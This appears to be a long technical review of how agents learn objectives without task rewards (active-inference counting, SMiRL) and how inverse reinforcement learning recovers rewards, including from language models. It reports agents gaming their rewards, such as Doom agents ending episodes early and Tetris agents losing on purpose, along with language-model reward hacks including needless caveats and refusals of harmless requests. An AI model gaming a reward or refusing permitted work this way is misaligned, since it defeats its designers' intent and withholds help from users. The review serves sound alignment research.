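Nore, the newer rule in the follow-up paper, is meant to keep preferences from becoming fixed. It mixes a random 30% of the agent's real experiences with imagined ones in which the agent seeks novel states, then adjusts the preferences to keep them spread out. In an unchanging lake, Nore's preferences kept shifting until the last episode, while Pepper's grew stronger with exposure. At the 50% and 75% levels of change, Nore agents also explored more.

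Changing preferences keep the hole-seeking agent from getting stuck, but it can still come to prefer outcomes nobody asked for, and it is no more likely to settle on the Frisbee. The follow-up suggests that such agents might later learn tasks faster from simple rewards, but the designer would then be specifying the goal through those rewards.

### Is a settled agent a successful one?

In Sajid and colleagues' view, the agent's ultimate goal is to "maintain a coherent phenotype and persist over time", where a phenotype is an organism's set of observable traits. By that standard the hole-seeker succeeds, because it has found a way of behaving and keeps to it, even though a game designer would have liked something else.

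The counting rule is a reasonable account of how organisms form preferences. The follow-up paper cites evidence that people come to prefer things simply because they see them often, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect.

The authors also argue that their approach escapes a circularity in reinforcement learning, in which rewards are whatever reinforces behaviour and the behaviour in question is whatever secures rewards. But the hole-seeker's preference is also circular. It goes to the hole because it prefers the hole, and it prefers the hole because it went there. This began with an accidental first fall, and it is hard to see why an accident should have more authority over what the agent ought to do than a designer's reward function has.

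A more practical drawback of using the criterion to test whether learning went well is that the hole-seeker and the Frisbee-seeker both pass, even though they want opposite things. The designer therefore can't tell from a pass which one they have. The word "persist" also adds little to the criterion on the lake, because nothing there can end the agent.

The criterion of consistent behaviour also fits poorly with Pepper. By that standard, the best Pepper agents would be the ones on the unchanging map, which hardly went anywhere. Yet the Pepper paper presents continued exploration in a changing world as a strength. One can reconcile the two by saying that an agent should be as settled as its world allows, but then success also depends on the world, and it still doesn't depend on what the designer intended.

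The Pepper paper itself warns, however, that dropping the reward removes the designer's clear channel for setting goals. This is compatible with the earlier position, since that concerns when an agent counts as having learned a preference, while the warning concerns what the designer gives up by letting it learn one. But the warning is what matters for whether the learned objective is the intended one, and the lake runs support it. The agents in those runs were competent, learned quickly, and acted on what they had learned, so when one ended up in the hole, it was not because any part of the system had failed.

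### What has followed since

Researchers have cited these experiments more often than they have repeated them. In 2025, Torresan and colleagues mentioned preference learning as an exception to the rule that someone must specify an active-inference agent's preferences in advance, but then compared specified preferences. In 2024, Murray-Smith and colleagues still gave Pepper as their example of an agent that forms preferences without external reward, but neither group reran the lake experiments.

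The most similar recent work is *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors* (2025), which starts from the observation that infants reach for things without being rewarded. It investigates whether an active-inference agent can come to pursue goals with only a "self-prior", a model of how probable each combination of sensations is, given the agent's own experience across several senses. This model is much richer than counts of three outcomes on a grid, but the agent's preferences still come from its own history, so the designer's intent has no more influence on them than it did in the lake gridworld.

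*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, 2026) studies agents with several objectives whose importance changes with events, in a queueing system, a maze and a set of continuous-control tasks. The agents infer which objectives matter at the moment, and after a change they outperform agents that give each objective a fixed weight. This is good evidence that an agent can keep up with shifting priorities. But these objectives come with the task, and the researchers measure success against them, whereas the lake agents were given no objectives.

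Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that designing rewards takes an ever larger human workforce, that this will hold back agents meant to learn from their own experience, and that active inference could replace continuous reward engineering. The labour is a real problem, but Murray-Smith and colleagues, who also favour active inference, say that aligning an agent's drive to minimise surprise with the system's intended purpose requires explicit modelling of preferences. The lake results support them. The agents that reliably fetched the Frisbee were those whose designers had specified, in nats, a preference for fetching it, and the others fetched it if they happened to find it first.

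## When do self-learned preferences coincide with the designer's task?

On the frozen lake, the Frisbee and the hole were equally easy to reach and impossible to leave, so an agent that learned from its own outcomes could as easily come to want either. Many tasks are less symmetrical. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and pile up unless the player clears them, so a player who only wants the board to look as it usually does has to play well. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents on this idea in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning.

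### How the agent earns its reward

A SMiRL agent gets no reward from the designer. It keeps a record of the states it has visited and earns more for reaching states that resemble them. One episode runs as follows:

1. The record starts with only the opening state.
2. The agent picks an action, using the current state, a summary of the record and the number of steps so far.
3. The world moves to a new state s.
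4. The agent receives the reward log p(s). Here p is a density, a probability model fitted to the states already in the record.
5. The agent adds s to the record and refits p.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn a higher total.

The Tetris board in these experiments was 4 squares wide and 10 high, and the density stored how often each of the 40 squares had been filled. Suppose one square has been filled on one of the ten steps so far. On the next step, it contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward if it is empty and ln 0.1, or −2.30, if it is filled. A growing pile keeps filling squares that used to be empty, and each of them lowers the agent's reward.

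Early luck affects SMiRL differently from the counting rule on the lake. The counting agent carried its preferences from one episode to the next, so one fall could fix them. SMiRL clears the record after every episode and keeps only the policy, which it trains on the total reward for the whole episode. The agent can therefore compare different ways of making its experience predictable, including ways that start with something unfamiliar.

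The agent planned this way in a maze with pursuing enemies. It could escape to a safe room, but the doors on the way moved between episodes. The trained agent searched for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less later. It explored far enough to find the room only after Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new places.

Even without the influence of early luck, the agent wouldn't have fetched the Frisbee. The most predictable thing it can do on the lake is push against the edge on square 1 until time runs out, and a well-trained SMiRL agent should do that.

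### Where it worked

In results averaged over six random seeds, the SMiRL agents played Tetris almost perfectly, with no deaths, after 3,000 rounds of training. They did as well as an agent trained directly on the game's penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking agents, ICM and RND, which earn reward for surprising states, got worse as they trained because they built increasingly varied piles of blocks.

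Results were similar in the video game Doom, also over six seeds. SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty seekers took more damage over time. In a third set of tests, with 12 seeds, a simulated humanoid had to stay upright at the edge of a cliff, on a moving treadmill, or on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three, while the pure novelty seekers jumped off the cliff. On the treadmill, SMiRL alone didn't find a good walking gait, but it did better with some novelty-seeking added.

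These problems were small even in 2019, with Tetris pieces of only three squares each, but they help show why an agent with no task reward did what its designers wanted. Each world becomes disordered if the agent does nothing in particular, and the designer's task is to keep order by keeping the pile low, the player undamaged or the robot on its feet. Falling off a cliff puts a robot into poses it has rarely been in, so an agent that prefers familiar poses has a reason to stay on top.

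The match also depended partly on changes the designers made to the games. Berseth and colleagues report in their appendix that the Doom agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because this returned them to a familiar starting state. The researchers prevented this by turning on "god mode" during training. In Tetris, the agents could keep their surprise low by quickly stacking pieces into a single tower and losing. The researchers therefore made the game restart within the same episode, with the record still running, so the agent had to clear rows to keep the board predictable.

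Dying quickly was an effective way to minimise surprise until the designers changed the rules for when an episode ends. They built the goal of survival into those rules, although they never included it in the reward.

### Predicting where it should fail

Berseth and colleagues proposed a measure of whether a world suits the method. They estimated the entropy of the states visited by three agents: SMiRL, the novelty seeker RND and an agent with a random policy. Entropy is average surprise, so it is high when an agent's states are varied and hard to predict. The relative entropy gap is

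gap = (H_RND − H_random) + (H_SMiRL − H_random)

where H is each agent's entropy. In Tetris the three estimates were 18.6 for RND, 17.1 for the random agent and 5.2 for SMiRL. The novelty seeker could add only 1.5 to the disorder that was there anyway, while SMiRL removed 11.9, and the gap is 1.5 − 11.9 = −10.4.

| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
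| Doom: DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom: TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A strongly negative gap means that the world is disorderly by default and that an agent can reduce the disorder. A positive gap means that making anything new happen takes skill. In Berzerk, SMiRL ended up barely more orderly than random play, so an agent there gains little by learning to avoid surprise. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

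The gap has some limits as a forecast because computing it requires training both agents and the estimates rest on three seeds. River Raid's gap of 0.3 looks neutral because two failures cancel out. SMiRL ended with more entropy than the random agent, and the novelty seeker ended with less.

More importantly, the formula doesn't include what the designer wants. Space Invaders has almost the same gap as the TakeCover scenario in Doom, where SMiRL worked. But in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found that in a simplified version of Space Invaders, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one. Playing that game well doesn't make it more or less predictable, so an agent that controls entropy has no particular reason to play it well.

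### Letting the agent choose whether to seek surprise

Hugessen and colleagues built two small worlds, one suited to minimising surprise and the other to maximising it. In Butterflies, the agent should catch insects that move at random. A surprise-minimising agent does so, because a caught butterfly no longer moves. In Maze, the agent should find an exit in a world where nothing else moves, and the same agent stands still. Surprise-maximising agents find the exit but avoid the butterflies. Critics of surprise minimisation call the failure in Maze the dark-room problem, because an agent that only minimises surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, ran the surprise-minimising method SMiRL on a maze of this kind with 15 seeds. Even in its best stretch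 of 20 episodes, it reached the exit only about 1% of the time.

The surprise-adaptive agent that Hugessen and colleagues propose tries both. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options pays best, decides whether surprise will count for or against the agent. Afterwards the bandit receives the payoff

|H_episode − H_random| / H_random

which is large if the agent changed the world's entropy a lot in either direction. Berseth's figures show how this would work, if RND stands in for the surprise-maximiser. In Tetris, avoiding surprise changes entropy by 70% and seeking it by 9%, so the bandit should settle on avoiding it. In Berzerk the changes are about 2% and 10%, and the bandit should choose to seek it.

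Across five seeds, the adaptive agent found the exit in Maze and survived in Tetris. In a simplified version of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, it also matched an agent trained on the score. This is an improvement over an agent that always avoids surprise or always seeks it.

The butterfly experiments are less encouraging. The designer always wanted the agent to catch the butterflies, but changing only their number changed whether it did. When butterflies were very sparse on a large map, the adaptive agent caught almost all of them. When they were dense, even a random agent caught many, so the adaptive agent avoided them because that was the way to differ most from a random agent. At densities in between, it switched between catching and avoiding them.

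Furutanpey and Dustdar avoid the switching by using one reward for both attitudes. Their agent, PRIME, is rewarded for surprise it can learn to explain and penalized for randomness it can't. It should explore while there is something to learn, then settle into calmer states. In the maze, it reached the exit in 79% of episodes during its best stretch of 20, but in only 4% of the last 20 episodes of training. An agent trained on the task reward was still reaching the exit every time on 14 of the 15 seeds.

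The theory behind PRIME predicts this decline. The agent sought the exit only because it was new, so it had no reason to go there once nothing in the maze was new. The researchers suggest saving the agent at its peak and then adapting it with a task reward. This is sensible, but the task reward, rather than its learned preferences, then keeps the agent on the task.

### Putting the designer's intent back in

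If a designer can't rely on the world to favour the task, there are several ways to shape what the agent learns from.

One way to bring an agent's preferences closer to the designer's task is to seed its record with examples of the desired outcome. In the Tetris example, the agent lost 2.30 for filling a square that had usually been empty. If the record instead begins with boards in which that square is filled nine times out of ten, the penalties for filling it and leaving it empty swap, and the agent does better by filling it. Berseth and colleagues started the record with a picture of a box in one test and a checkerboard in another, and the agents built boards that resembled them. They show example boards but no success rates, so the tests show that seeding can work but not how reliably. In a separate test, they combined SMiRL with a reward for walking and seeded the record with eight recordings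 of a walking humanoid. The robot learned faster and fell less often.

Seeding serves the same purpose as the starting counts in the lake example, but its influence probably lasts longer. An agent that keeps its counts between episodes can gradually add enough of its own to outweigh the designer's. SMiRL starts a new record each episode, so the seed should regain its full influence each time.

A designer can also choose what the agent observes. Berseth and colleagues point out that adding or removing a type of observation changes what surprises the agent, and suggest that people might specify tasks this way without designing a reward. But an agent with a camera can often make its view predictable by pointing the camera at something dull, much as the Pepper agents came to prefer grey walls. *Information is Power* (2021) instead has the agent learn a model of the world's hidden state and minimise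 the entropy of the hidden states it visits, rather than the entropy of its camera images. The agents learned to seek out and control moving things outside their immediate view, including in several 3D environments. This method keeps the agent from evading the task by looking at something dull, but the agent will try to control whatever moves, whether or not the designer wanted it left alone.

### Using someone else's record

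SMiRL's reward is the log probability of the next state under a density fitted to the agent's own history. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) uses nearly the same expression but fits the density to an expert's history. The agent learns from 5,000 pairs of consecutive expert observations which observation the expert tends to reach after each one. The agent's reward is the log probability of reaching such an observation, plus a term for information gained, which made little difference.

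The benefit is clearest in MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must first roll away from the goal to gain enough speed to climb a hill. A fixed preference for being near the goal discourages this detour, and agents with that preference learned little. The expert's record includes the detour, and agents that learned from this record did about as well, averaged over 50 runs, as agents that simply copied the expert's actions, though they did worse at balancing a pole.

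An expert's record is better evidence of the designer's intent than the outcomes an agent happens to reach, but a density fitted to that record still treats frequent states as preferred ones. If the expert is a driver who is often stuck in traffic, the agent would learn to prefer being in traffic.

In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026), a robot begins with five expert demonstrations and learns preferences only from successful episodes, whether the expert's or its own. It plans by comparing the reward it predicts for its own course of action with the reward it predicts for the preferred one, so it can depart from the expert's way if that turns out to be worse.

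This robot succeeded at least 94% of the time on 24 of 32 simulated tasks, and no competing method beat it on any task. Its lowest success rate was 8%, for inserting a peg from the side. On physical robot arms, it succeeded in 89% of attempts at picking up a block and 34% of attempts at a reaching task.

With this filter, the agent in the lake task would add to its counts only after episodes in which it got the Frisbee. The hole-seeking agent could then never have formed its preference for holes, however often it fell in. But the filter needs a signal of success, which the designers supplied in these tasks as a reward.

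### Specifying the route as well as the goal

A designer can go further and write the preferences out in full. Torresan and colleagues did this for their agents on the 3×3 grid, comparing four versions. The preferences were either hard, with nearly all the probability on one square, or soft, with some on nearby squares. Both hard and soft preferences either specified only the final square or also set an intermediate goal for each step, which is called goal shaping. Each agent had 200 episodes. Six of the 256 possible four-move plans reach the goal.

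Only the agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals stopped failing after the first few episodes. Some agents with soft preferences and intermediate goals still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without intermediate goals, agents' success rates collapsed around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most later episodes. Among these agents, those with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones.

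The agents with intermediate goals made fewer mistakes but learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six routes and kept to it, while the others eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the others' wider knowledge might help if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this. It probably would, because an agent with a goal for every step prefers to be on a particular square at a particular time, and that preference is no longer useful if a wall blocks the square.

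The hole-seeking agent on the lake learned a schedule of the same kind, preferring ice for the first three steps and the hole afterwards, but it acquired this schedule by accident rather than from a designer. Even the designer's schedule captures only part of the intent, because someone who wants the agent to reach the far corner presumably doesn't care which of the six routes it takes.

### The condition for a match

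Self-learned preferences coincide with the designer's task when the behaviour that the environment makes stable is the behaviour the designer wants. For a surprise-minimising agent, the most predictable behaviour it can find has to be one the designer would rank highly. Even if the intended behaviour is stable, another may be more stable. In Tetris, good play was always fairly predictable, but losing on purpose was a competing way to minimise surprise until the researchers changed the rules.

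A simulation of office energy use shows how easily a designer can miss such a case. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to set hourly electricity prices for office workers, so that they would use less power when it was expensive. They added SMiRL's reward to the main one, which measured the building's energy costs. Giving SMiRL's reward a weight of 0.12 cut training time by about half, but at weights of 0.25 or more, the controller did worse than without it.

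The faster controller moved all consumption out of the expensive hours, much of it to just before them. This keeps the building's electricity costs low and is very regular from day to day, but if many buildings did it, the grid would face a new peak. Arnold and colleagues argue that the main reward is at fault because it didn't account for the grid, and that SMiRL is not. That seems right, since the controller without SMiRL also shifted demand in response to the same prices.

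Surprise minimisation can protect against badly specified rewards only if the intended behaviour is the usual one. At the end of their paper, Berseth and colleagues hope that it might do so by discouraging unusual behaviour, which is likely to be unintended. The energy simulation counts against this hope, because the spike before the peak became the usual behaviour and SMiRL rewarded the controller for repeating it every day.

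## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer an objective from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an objective from the choices a demonstrator makes, whereas the counting agents on the lake adopted their most frequent outcomes as objectives.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as finding the reward function an actor is optimising, given a record of its behaviour over time. They suggested that this function could help explain how animals and people learn, and could be used to train an agent when nobody had managed to write a reward function down.

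An agent can also imitate a demonstrator without inferring any reward, but imitation tends to fail when the situation changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a test with a simulated four-legged ant. An agent trained to match an expert's behaviour failed completely once the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs. An agent using a reward recovered by a form of IRL developed a new crawling gait.

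### Three models of the demonstrator

Getting from behaviour to a reward requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. This assumption is the behavioural model. The three standard ones all use Q(s, a), the discounted total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s:

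- Optimal. The demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q.
- Boltzmann-rational. The demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so better actions are likelier but mistakes happen. Q assumes perfect choices from the next step on.
- Maximum causal entropy. The formula is the same, but the demonstrator also values keeping its choices random, and Q includes the value of that randomness at later steps.

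A large β means that the demonstrator nearly always picks the better action. (In the formula for active-inference agents, β divided instead of multiplying, so a large β meant more randomness. The two conventions agree at β = 1.)

If we assume that an agent acts optimally, its behaviour implies a set of inequalities that its reward must satisfy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives these for rewards that depend only on the state. The demonstrated action must lead to a next state worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action. If an agent on square 5 of the lake always steps down into the hole on square 8, then square 8 must be worth at least as much as squares 2, 4 and 6. Many rewards satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore uses a rule of thumb to choose among them,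 preferring a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as clearly as possible.

This model handles occasional mistakes badly. Suppose the agent steps into the hole 99 times and onto the Frisbee's square once. If every choice was optimal, the two moves must be equally good, so an observer using this model would conclude that the agent has no preference between the hole and the Frisbee.

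The other two models allow for slips but can lead to different inferences from the same behaviour. Suppose one corridor lies behind a left-hand door and two lie behind a right-hand door, all three end in the same reward, and there is no discounting. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each door half the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the value of a state is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), summed over the available actions, so with β = 1 the second corridor adds ln 2 to the value of going through the right-hand door. The demonstrator then picks that door twice as often as the left-hand one and takes each corridor a third of the time. An observer who sees this two-to-one split will infer a preference worth ln 2 for the right-hand door under the Boltzmann model, and no preference under maximum causal entropy.

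Economists derived the maximum-causal-entropy formula from different assumptions. In their models, people always choose the best option, but which option is best depends partly on temporary, private reasons that an observer can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if those reasons follow a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, the economists' model and maximum causal entropy predict identical behaviour from the same reward. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone who chose the worse-looking option likes variety or had a private reason.

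### From a record to a reward

The observer usually describes each step by a few features, such as "in the hole" or "at the Frisbee", because most records contain too little data to determine a separate reward for every state and action. The observer gives each feature a weight, and the reward for a step is the weighted sum of its features. The observer then adds up each feature over an episode, with discounting, and averages the totals over the record to get the demonstrator's feature counts. Two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are.

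Maximum-entropy IRL considers the policies whose expected counts match the demonstrator's, and picks the most random of them so as to assume as little as possible beyond the data. The weights that produce this policy are also the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. An algorithm can find them by following the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is

observed feature counts − expected feature counts

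where the expected counts come from the policy that the current weights imply. Rawat and Rust break one update into three steps:

1. Work backwards from future rewards to find Q for each action, and from Q the policy.
2. Run this policy forwards to find the feature counts it would produce.
3. Add to each weight a small multiple of its observed count minus its expected count.

If the demonstrator visits the hole more often than the model predicts, the algorithm increases the hole's weight, and the model then predicts more visits. The weights stop changing when the predicted and observed counts match.

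Take a junction where one path leads to the hole and the other to the Frisbee, and either choice ends the episode. An agent goes to the hole 9 times in 10. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice, so the Frisbee's reward can stay at 0 while w is the reward for the hole. With β = 1, the model predicts the hole with probability exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1). Starting from w = 0 and adding the whole difference each time gives:

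| Updates | w | Predicted share of holes | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| limit | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 0.90 | 0 |

For a single choice, w can be calculated directly, without any updates. Odds of nine to one mean that exp(w) = 9, so the hole's inferred advantage is ln 9, or about 2.2. An observer who assumed β = 2 would infer half that. If the agent had gone to the hole every time, w would have grown without limit, which is one reason to penalise large weights or start from a prior.

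The method also works on real records. Rawat and Rust report that maximum-entropy IRL correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample from Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

### Running IRL on a hole-seeker

Suppose the agent at the junction learned its preferences by counting, with counts of 9 for the hole and 1 for the Frisbee. Its log preferences differ by ln 9. With β = 1 and nothing left to learn, it goes to the hole 9 times in 10. IRL recovers ln 9 from these choices, so the inference gap is zero apart from sampling error.

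However, the intent gap is large, at 10.2 nats. The preferences Sajid and colleagues set by hand put the hole 8 nats below the Frisbee, while this agent's preferences put it 2.2 nats above. A longer record would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

Training a new agent on the recovered reward could make the behaviour worse, because a reinforcement learner that fully maximises a reward of 2.2 for the hole will go there every time instead of nine times in ten.

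IRL avoids one mistake of the counting rule, which adds to the hole's tally for every step the agent is stuck there. Being stuck in a hole isn't evidence of wanting to be there, so only the choice to go in should affect the estimate. In IRL, the model predicts those steps after any fall, because no action leads out of the hole, so they don't change the estimate. If a fall means 13 steps in the hole and the reward accrues at each one, the rewards for those steps add up to ln 9, or about 0.17 per step without discounting.

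The agent still makes the choice, though, and IRL serves the designer's intent only if the demonstrator acts on that intent. Route planning nearly meets this condition, since most travellers want a good route and the designer of a map service wants to offer them one. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that used 110 million trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

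Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that an inferred reward can match people's paths without capturing their preferences. If drivers never take a road because they don't know about it, a flexible reward function can assign it a low value, as if they disliked it. The reward will then fit today's traffic but may mispredict what drivers do when another road closes.

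### Why a robot shouldn't want the coffee

Copying the demonstrator's reward can be a mistake even when the demonstrator wants exactly what the designer intends. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. A robot can learn this by IRL, but if it adopts the person's reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself rather than for the person. The paper proposes giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and letting it learn what that reward is.

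They also object to IRL's assumption that a demonstrator does the task efficiently. Someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain these things, and the robot could ask questions.

Cooperative IRL turns the inference into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that only the human knows. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the human acts. Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching the robot about θ and the robot gains by learning it, with no separate reward for teaching or learning.

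Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

- If the human makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as an expert's best choice infers that θ is below one half, averaging 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9.
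- If the human makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00. The robot infers that θ is one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total.

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The same choice is better for the human whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The best demonstration for teaching a task is therefore not always the best way to do it.

The researchers tested this on a grid, using 500 randomly drawn rewards with three features and 500 with ten. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, and an algorithm played the human. Demonstrations designed to teach did better than expert demonstrations on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost through errors in its estimate. In one example, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little else. The teaching demonstration visited both high-reward areas. People may not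 teach as well as the algorithm, but they often slow down or exaggerate when they show someone how to do something.

Cooperative IRL requires the human to know θ and the robot's initial distribution to include it. The best pair of policies also depends on both players agreeing on a strategy beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible in practice. The games are hard to solve, though *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a faster exact method that uses the human's full knowledge of the reward.

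Still, in a cooperative game, the hole-seeker would learn a lot about θ from a person rushing to pull it out of the hole, but nothing from falling in. The robot would then be learning that person's reward, which matches the designer's intent only if the person and the designer want the same thing.

### Recovering the objectives of language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to score responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this practice as a form of IRL, since it builds a reward from human data. Researchers have also begun to run IRL on the trained models, looking for a reward that would explain how training changed their responses. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) was an early example. To check the inferred reward, researchers can train a model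 on a known reward, withhold that reward from the IRL method, and compare the two.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with the language model Llama-2-7B and five reward models. For each prompt, the method took one response from the trained model and four from the original model, and learned a score that picks out the trained model's response. The reasoning is the same as at the junction, except that the baseline is how often the original model gives each response, rather than an even split. If the original model gave two answers equally often and the trained model gives one of them nine times as often as the other, the favoured answer's reward is higher by ln 9, in units set by the training.

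Across the five reward models, the recovered and true rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and ranked the same response higher in 84–88% of pairs. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on each recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the model trained on the true reward. The retrained models won 45.8–49.2% of these comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference in quality. In a separate comparison, a model that only imitated the trained model's responses won 38.5%.

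Retraining is a useful check because a reward can describe existing responses well and still be a bad training target. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then used Bayesian IRL to infer a probability distribution over possible rewards, rather than a single reward, and narrowed it with five successive batches of paired responses.

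A model retrained on the average reward after the first batch learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, off-topic or abruptly cut-off text. With rewards from the second batch onward, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. The narrowing distribution is weaker evidence by itself. Updating in batches narrowed the distribution far more than a single round of inference did, but accuracy was similar, which means much of the added confidence didn't come with better predictions. Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. The recovered reward identified the trained model's response in only about 73% of pairs, and moving from a 1-billion- to an 8-billion-parameter model barely helped.

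In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the true reward more accurately by giving extra weight to pairs of responses that the inferred reward misranked or scored almost equally. They used four small models, with 20,000 pairs for each. After retraining, toxicity was about 6% with their method and 9% with standard IRL, against 4% with the true reward.

One check isn't enough, because an inferred reward can evidently sort responses into toxic and non-toxic well without scoring them as the true reward does. In the paper's other results, the version that classified responses best, which found its difficult pairs without toxicity labels, was further from the true reward than standard IRL was. Its distance was 0.82, compared with 0.69 and 0.71 for the two standard methods, on a measure that ignores differences of scale and offset. A version that used the labels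 had a distance of 0.63. According to the paper's text, the label-free version had the lowest distance, but the paper's table contradicts this.

All these comparisons measure the inference gap. The true reward was a classifier or a reward model, which can fail to capture what developers want, so a perfect reconstruction would reproduce its errors.

Beigi and colleagues also tried to identify which parts of the recovered reward were errors. They broke it into features and flagged those that contributed unusually strongly to the scores of known reward hacks, which are responses that score well without being good. The flagged features included wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and stock refusals. Retraining with a penalty on these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 90% of harmful ones.

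IRL found the objective the model was pursuing, but people had to identify the unwanted parts by supplying roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. If nobody has recognised a hack well enough to label it, the method is likely to keep the part of the reward that encourages it.

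## Does behaviour determine a single objective?

When the agent at the junction chose the hole nine times in ten, IRL estimated that the hole's reward was about 2.2 higher than the Frisbee's. The observer had set the Frisbee's reward to 0, but rewards of 100 for the Frisbee and 102.2 for the hole would have fitted the choices just as well. In larger worlds, reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ by much more than an added constant. A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data leave several versions equally possible.

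### Changes that behaviour doesn't reveal

Skalse and Abate write the reward as R(s, a, s′), the number an agent gets for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Several kinds of change can turn R into a different reward function R′ and leave behaviour as it was:

- Constant shift: R′ = R + c. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, provided all episodes last equally long. (If the episode ended at the Frisbee, a bonus for every step would reward dawdling.)
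- Rescaling: R′ = cR, where c is positive, as when the Frisbee pays 1 instead of 100.
- Potential shaping: R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here Φ, the potential, can be any rule that gives a number to each state.
- Next-state redistribution: E[R′(s, a, s′)] = E[R(s, a, s′)] for every state and action, where E averages over the possible next states. R′ and R divide the same expected reward differently among those states.

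Potential shaping can make a reward function look very different. Suppose γ = 0.9, the Frisbee on square 6 of the lake is worth 100, and Φ is 500 on square 5 and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto square 5 now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 500 = 450, and stepping off it incurs a penalty of 500. The route 1–2–5–6 earns 0.9 × 450 + 0.81 × (100 − 500) = 81. The route 1–2–3–6, which avoids square 5, also earns 81, and both routes earned 81 before the change. The penalty comes one move after the bonus, so discounting shrinks it to 450 and the two cancel. The agent would treat square 5 as it did before, though someone reading the new reward function might conclude that the agent loves that square.

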